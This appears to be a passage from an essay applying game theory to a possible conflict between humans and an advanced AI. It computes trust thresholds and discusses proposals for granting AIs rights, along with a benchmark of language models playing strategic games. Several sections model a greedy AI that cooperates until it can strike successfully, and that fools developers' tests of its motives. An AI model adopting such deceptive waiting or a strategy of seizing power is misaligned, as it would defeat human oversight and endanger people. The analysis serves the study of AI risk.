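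Powell's analysis helps explain one advantage of gradual transfers of power over surrender, which is that many small transfers are less likely to provoke a war than one large one. But humans cannot tell from gradual transfers whether the AI is greedy, because a greedy AI would have reason to cooperate until it had enough authority for an attack to succeed, and then to strike. Mossakowski and Grass hope that such an AI would have come to hold cooperative values by then. They also discuss an equilibrium in which each side tries to do what is best for the other, but concede that current AI development meets none of the conditions for it. Developers cannot read their systems' goals, AIs have no reason to believe that humans are trying to promote their welfare, and AIs have no recourse against humans who break their word.

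## Measuring how much trust peace needs

Whether a stag hunt ends in peace or war depends on how much the two sides trust each other, and the payoffs determine how much trust is enough. Humans who would lose little by holding back can do so even if they barely trust the AI, but humans who could lose everything need to be nearly certain that it will hold back too.

### The trust threshold

Suppose one side thinks there is a probability p that the other will hold back. If it holds back too, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S, because it gets the peace payoff when it is right about the other side and the victim payoff when it is wrong. If it attacks, it can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is the better move when

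p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the gain from sparing a peaceful opponent instead of striking it, weighted by the chance that the opponent is peaceful. The right side is the loss from holding back against an attacker, weighted by the chance of an attack. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the simplest stag hunt, with R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/2, so a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. The threshold's numerator, P − S, is the side's fear, so a side with more to fear needs more trust. For a greedy side, R − T is negative, and holding back is the worse move even if it is certain the other will hold back (p = 1).

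The deep-integration table, in which the AI and the human economy depend on each other, gives low thresholds. Peace is worth 4000 to each side, war 500, and the victim of an attack gets 0. Humans get 2000 from a successful strike, so their threshold is 500/(2000 + 500) = 0.2. The AI gets 3000, so its threshold is 500/(1000 + 500), or one third. Humans do better by not attacking unless they think the chance of an AI attack is above 80%.

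This game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which humans attack with probability 0.67 and the AI with probability 0.8, so war breaks out 53% of the time and peace survives only 7% of the time. Each attack probability is just one minus the other side's threshold, so low thresholds make both probabilities high. A side will choose at random only if both its moves have the same expected payoff, which happens when the other side holds back with a probability equal to the first side's threshold. To keep humans undecided, the AI has to hold back 20% of the time and therefore attack 80% of the time.

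The two sides would also be unlikely to stay at this equilibrium. If humans thought the AI would hold back 21% of the time instead of 20%, their best move would be to hold back for certain, and an AI that saw this would do the same. The mixed equilibrium is also a poor forecast because its probabilities move the wrong way when payoffs change. Raising the human peace payoff from 4000 to 6000 lowers the human threshold to one ninth, so the AI's attack probability in the mixed equilibrium rises from 80% to 89%. But peace has become more attractive to humans and nothing about the AI has changed, so there is no reason to expect more attacks.

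### When defeat means extinction

A victim payoff of 0 is hard to defend for humans if an unopposed AI attack would kill everyone. If extinction is worth −20,000 to them and the other deep-integration payoffs stay the same, their fear rises from 500 to 20,500, and their threshold becomes 20,500/22,500, or about 0.91. They would then accept only about a 9% risk of attack, down from 80%.

This calculation leaves out the chance that humans go extinct by losing a war or by launching a strike that fails. If they lose half of all wars, and each defeat means extinction, the war payoff falls to −9500. Fighting back then helps them less, so the threshold drops. If one strike in ten on a peaceful AI fails and ends in extinction, the strike payoff falls from 2000 to −200, which makes holding back even more attractive.

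| What humans count | T | R | P | S | Human threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep integration as published | 2000 | 4000 | 500 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Extinction if humans hold back and the AI attacks | 2000 | 4000 | 500 | −20,000 | 0.91 |
| Extinction also after half of all wars | 2000 | 4000 | −9500 | −20,000 | 0.84 |
| Extinction also after one strike in ten | −200 | 4000 | −9500 | −20,000 | 0.71 |

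So the risk of extinction is a reason for caution about both moves. It adds to humans' fear, and so raises the threshold, only to the extent that fighting gives them a better chance of survival than submitting.

### Trade that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

The formula does not help with Salib and Goldstein's original table, because both sides are greedy there. Their proposal to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages would change this. Salib and Goldstein start from an ordinary sale in which a buyer values some goods at 6 and the seller values them at 1. If they trade at a price of 3, each ends up with 3. Without a court to enforce the deal, each side does better by taking what the other provides and giving nothing in return, so the sale is itself a small prisoner's dilemma and no trade takes place. An enforceable contract removes the gain from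 cheating. In their example, if only one party performs, each ends up with 2, so each does better by performing, whatever the other does.

A contract between the two sides never to attack each other would not work, because a successful attack might leave no courts to enforce it. Small bargains don't have this problem. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. Under present law the owner could take the computing time back, so the AI would need property rights as well as contracts.

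After 1,667 exchanges worth 3 each, trade has brought each side slightly more than the 5000 it could get from a surprise attack.

| Contract-rights game | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trade | just over 5000, just over 5000 | 0, 5000 |
| Humans attack | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

Salib and Goldstein say that the game with trade is a stag hunt. Trade therefore creates a peaceful equilibrium that did not exist before, but it doesn't guarantee peace.

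Research on human conflict supports the general idea that trade can promote peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but the people involved already understood each other's motives far better than humans would understand an AGI's. The results also do not show whether trade worked by raising the value of peace or by building trust.

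### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

When a game has several equilibria, game theorists have two well-known ways to argue that players will reach a particular one. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium. Risk dominance, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, concerns how much a player loses by being wrong about the other. In a symmetric stag hunt, peace is risk dominant if holding back is the better move for a side that thinks the other is equally likely to hold back or attack, which is the same as having a threshold below one half. If the two sides have different payoffs, peace is risk dominant when their thresholds add up to less than 1.

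Salib and Goldstein write that payoff dominance and risk dominance both "point towards cooperation as the single rational strategy" in the contract-rights game, because peace is worth far more than conflict. Peace is payoff dominant, since it gives each side more than 5000 and war gives each 1000. Whether peace is also risk dominant depends on how far its payoff to each side, R, exceeds 5000. With their numbers, a side does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the probability that the other side will do the same is above 1000/(R − 4000).

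| Value of peace to each side | Exchanges needed | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5001 | 1,667 | 0.999 |
| 6000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | about 3,333 | 0.17 |
| 14,000 | about 4,667 | 0.1 |
| 104,000 | about 34,667 | 0.01 |

Salib and Goldstein say the prisoner's dilemma has been overcome at 1,667 exchanges, but at that point a side would have to be 99.9% sure the other would hold back before doing so itself. War remains risk dominant until each side expects more than 2,000 exchanges. After that the confidence needed falls quickly, so their claim holds if both sides expect to trade for a long time, as Salib and Goldstein do. But an AI that saw a one-in-1,700 chance of trade ending after each exchange would value peace at 5,100 and need to be 91% sure that humans would hold back.

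The appendix to their article has a similar problem. It uses smaller numbers so that three rounds of trade are enough: peace is worth 12, a surprise attack 10, war 2, and being attacked 0. Salib and Goldstein call peace the unique risk-dominant equilibrium, but the threshold is 2/(2 + 2), or one half, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. A fourth round would fix this by raising the value of peace to 16 and lowering the threshold to one quarter, but the error shows that peace can be slightly better than a surprise attack without being risk-dominant.

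Risk dominance also doesn't measure how much trust each side needs. Suppose peace is worth 10,000 to both sides in the contract-rights game, and humans value extinction at −20,000. Peace is then the AI's better choice if it thinks the probability that humans will keep the peace is above 0.17. For humans, the threshold is 0.81. The thresholds add up to less than 1, so peace is still risk dominant, but humans should attack if they are only 75% sure that the AI will keep the peace. In the deep-integration game, a victim payoff of −20,000 gives thresholds of 0.91 and 0.33, which add up to more than 1, so war is risk dominant.

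Salib and Goldstein accept that other ways of coordinating will matter if the payoffs are closer together, or if either side doubts that the other is rational or understands the payoffs. They suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could force such systems to work for nothing, so sharing the gains with them would be a costly signal of peaceful intent. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that humans will hold back. If humans who intend peace grant early rights 80% of the time, and humans who intend to attack do so only 20% of the time, a grant of rights raises the AI's estimate to 73%. That is enough trust for peace when peace is worth 6000 to the AI. If humans gave up nothing by granting rights, both kinds would do it equally often and the estimate would stay at 40%.

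Granting an AI rights early might not be a sacrifice for humans, since voluntary trade with a weak AI could earn them more than forced labour. Salib and Goldstein reply that even then, granting rights would show that humans gain from cooperation. That would reassure the AI about the humans of the time, but a later government could repeal the law. Humans would also learn little about what the AI would do once it was strong, because a weak AI gives up nothing by accepting rights.

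### When humans cannot tell which AI they face

The analysis so far assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and is unsure only of its move. Humans may also be unsure whether they face a fearful AI, whose payoffs follow the stag hunt ranking, or a greedy one, whose payoffs follow the prisoner's dilemma ranking. Goldstein argues that AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two kinds might behave identically while they are weak. This doubt about motives can cause a war even when both sides agree on who would win.

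Take the deep-integration payoffs, with −20,000 for humans who hold back and are attacked, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is greedy. If a fearful AI would hold back, humans can compare their two moves:

- holding back is worth 0.9 × 4000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = 1600;
- attacking is worth 0.9 × 2000 + 0.1 × 500 = 1850.

Humans therefore attack. A fearful AI can work this out, and since it gets 500 by fighting and 0 by submitting, it attacks as well, leaving both sides with 500. Nine times out of ten, both sides would have preferred peace, which would have given them 4000 each. Humans would have done better, averaging 1600, if they and the fearful AI had both held back. But they cannot rely on that outcome, because if the fearful AI did hold back, they would gain by attacking it.

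Political scientists and economists, including Andrew Kydd, Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, have used models of this kind to study distrust and arms races between states.

The humans' doubt about the AI can lead to war if the AI is also unsure about them. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the humans in charge value defeat at −20,000 and a 30% chance that they value it at 0. Humans who value it at −20,000 attack, because a 10% chance of a greedy AI is more than they can accept. The AI therefore expects humans to hold back at most 30% of the time, which is below its threshold of one third, so it attacks even if it is only fearful. Humans who value defeat at 0 would have held back with as little as 20% trust, but they are now certain of an attack, so they fight too. War is the only equilibrium, even though there is only a 10% chance that the AI is greedy. If that chance were 8%,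 peace would be an equilibrium again, because even humans who value defeat at −20,000 could accept the risk of holding back.

Near the threshold, a little evidence about the AI's motives could determine whether there is war or peace. But the evidence has to distinguish a greedy AI from a fearful one. Suppose developers run a test that a fearful AI always passes. If a greedy AI fails it half the time, passing lowers the chance that the AI is greedy from 10% to about 5%, and humans can hold back. If the greedy AI knows what the test is for and passes 95% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%, and humans still attack. More tests would not help much if an AI that can fool one can also fool the others.

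Moving first would also help. The trust threshold compares peace with a successful strike on a peaceful AI. Humans who know the AI would foresee their attack should compare peace with war instead. If they can commit visibly to holding back, so that a fearful AI no longer has anything to fear, they do better to commit when the chance that the AI is fearful is above

(P − S) / (R − S).

In the example, this threshold is 20,500/24,000, or 0.85, compared with 0.91 when the two sides choose at the same time. Humans who are 90% sure of the AI would therefore keep the peace only if they could commit.

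The same formula can test whether Totschnig's advice to surrender really requires only moderate trust. With the published deep-integration payoffs, the threshold is only 0.125. If misplaced trust leads to extinction, the threshold is 0.85, which is not moderate. It falls to 0.44 if half of all wars would also end in human extinction, so the advice is most persuasive to someone who already expects a war to go badly. Surrender may also leave humans worse off than an ordinary promise to hold back, because they would give up the means to protect themselves later. If that cut the value of peace from 4000 to 2000, the threshold of 0.85 would rise to 0.93.

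### More than one turn

Mossakowski and Grass object that Totschnig's stag hunt is "too static" because each side gets only one turn. The same objection applies to Salib and Goldstein's original table, but not to the contract-rights game, which can run for thousands of rounds.

A game with more turns still has a trust threshold, because humans weigh the same four payoffs each time they decide whether to leave the AI alone. But both humans and the AI can learn something between decisions. This could raise trust, though an early misunderstanding could lower it.

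Mossakowski and Grass give an example of trust growing in stages. Cade, a system of cooperating AI agents built on a Claude model, at first needed its operator's approval for every action that affected the outside world. Over about three months, the operator and the system negotiated more freedom for it, until it could write emails and contact people on its own. The operator now checks the results instead of approving each step. The example shows that such an arrangement is practical, but it required only slight trust, because the harm from bad behaviour would have been some embarrassing emails. Good behaviour when so little is at stake is weak evidence of how an AI would behave if it could gain control of most of the world's resources by attacking.

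They also suggest giving both sides a shared source of information, such as a scientific model of the risks or a publicly negotiated constitution. This draws on Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a neutral source recommends a move to each player and no player gains by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. In a stag hunt, the source could recommend peace. That could give each side a reason to expect the other to hold back, though it would not lower either side's threshold, since the payoffs would be the same. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that legislation could signal that humans understand what each side gains from peace and intend to cooperate, even if it could not change those gains. Neither a shared source nor legislation of this kind works on a greedy AI.

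### How current language models play

Experiments might help to estimate how willing an AI is to hold back. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 high-stakes stories, each built on one of six standard games. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, the player is a defence minister who must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each model played against itself, and the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of cases.

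The games and the models both vary widely. The games include the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken, as well as plain coordination games, where players only have to make matching choices, and the battle of the sexes, where they want to match but prefer different options. In "no conflict" games, the best choice for each player is also the best for both. The table shows how often the models reached the best joint outcome.

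| Game | All 15 models | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| Battle of the sexes | 47% | 68% | 40% | 57% |
| Coordination | 80% | 91% | 81% | 89% |
| No conflict | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A purely self-interested player would never cooperate in a one-turn prisoner's dilemma but might well cooperate in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash roughly fits this pattern, while Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Their choices must depend on more than the payoffs in the stories, and the wording seems to matter a great deal. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models chose the self-interested move 91% of the time on average.

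They also tried changing the rules. Adding a trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each player raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, which gives some support to the idea of a shared source of recommendations. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points, and in chicken they made matters worse. When told that the other side would swerve, models often drove straight on, as greedy players would, and the share of crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

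The benchmark also shows that one situation can fit several games. Cobben and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to match entries in a public catalogue of AI risks to the six games. The entries that involved strategic interaction each fitted three games on average. A verbal description of a conflict between humans and an AI could be just as ambiguous.

These results are weak evidence about how a misaligned AGI would behave. The models chose for characters in invented stories and had nothing at stake themselves. All the games were symmetric, and a model that plays against itself faces an opponent that reasons as it does, whereas humans and an AGI would reason differently from each other. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers trained them to give answers that people approve of. It would be a mistake to use the 57% for stag hunts as p in the threshold formula, where it would favor peace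 if the threshold were 0.2 and war if it were 0.91.
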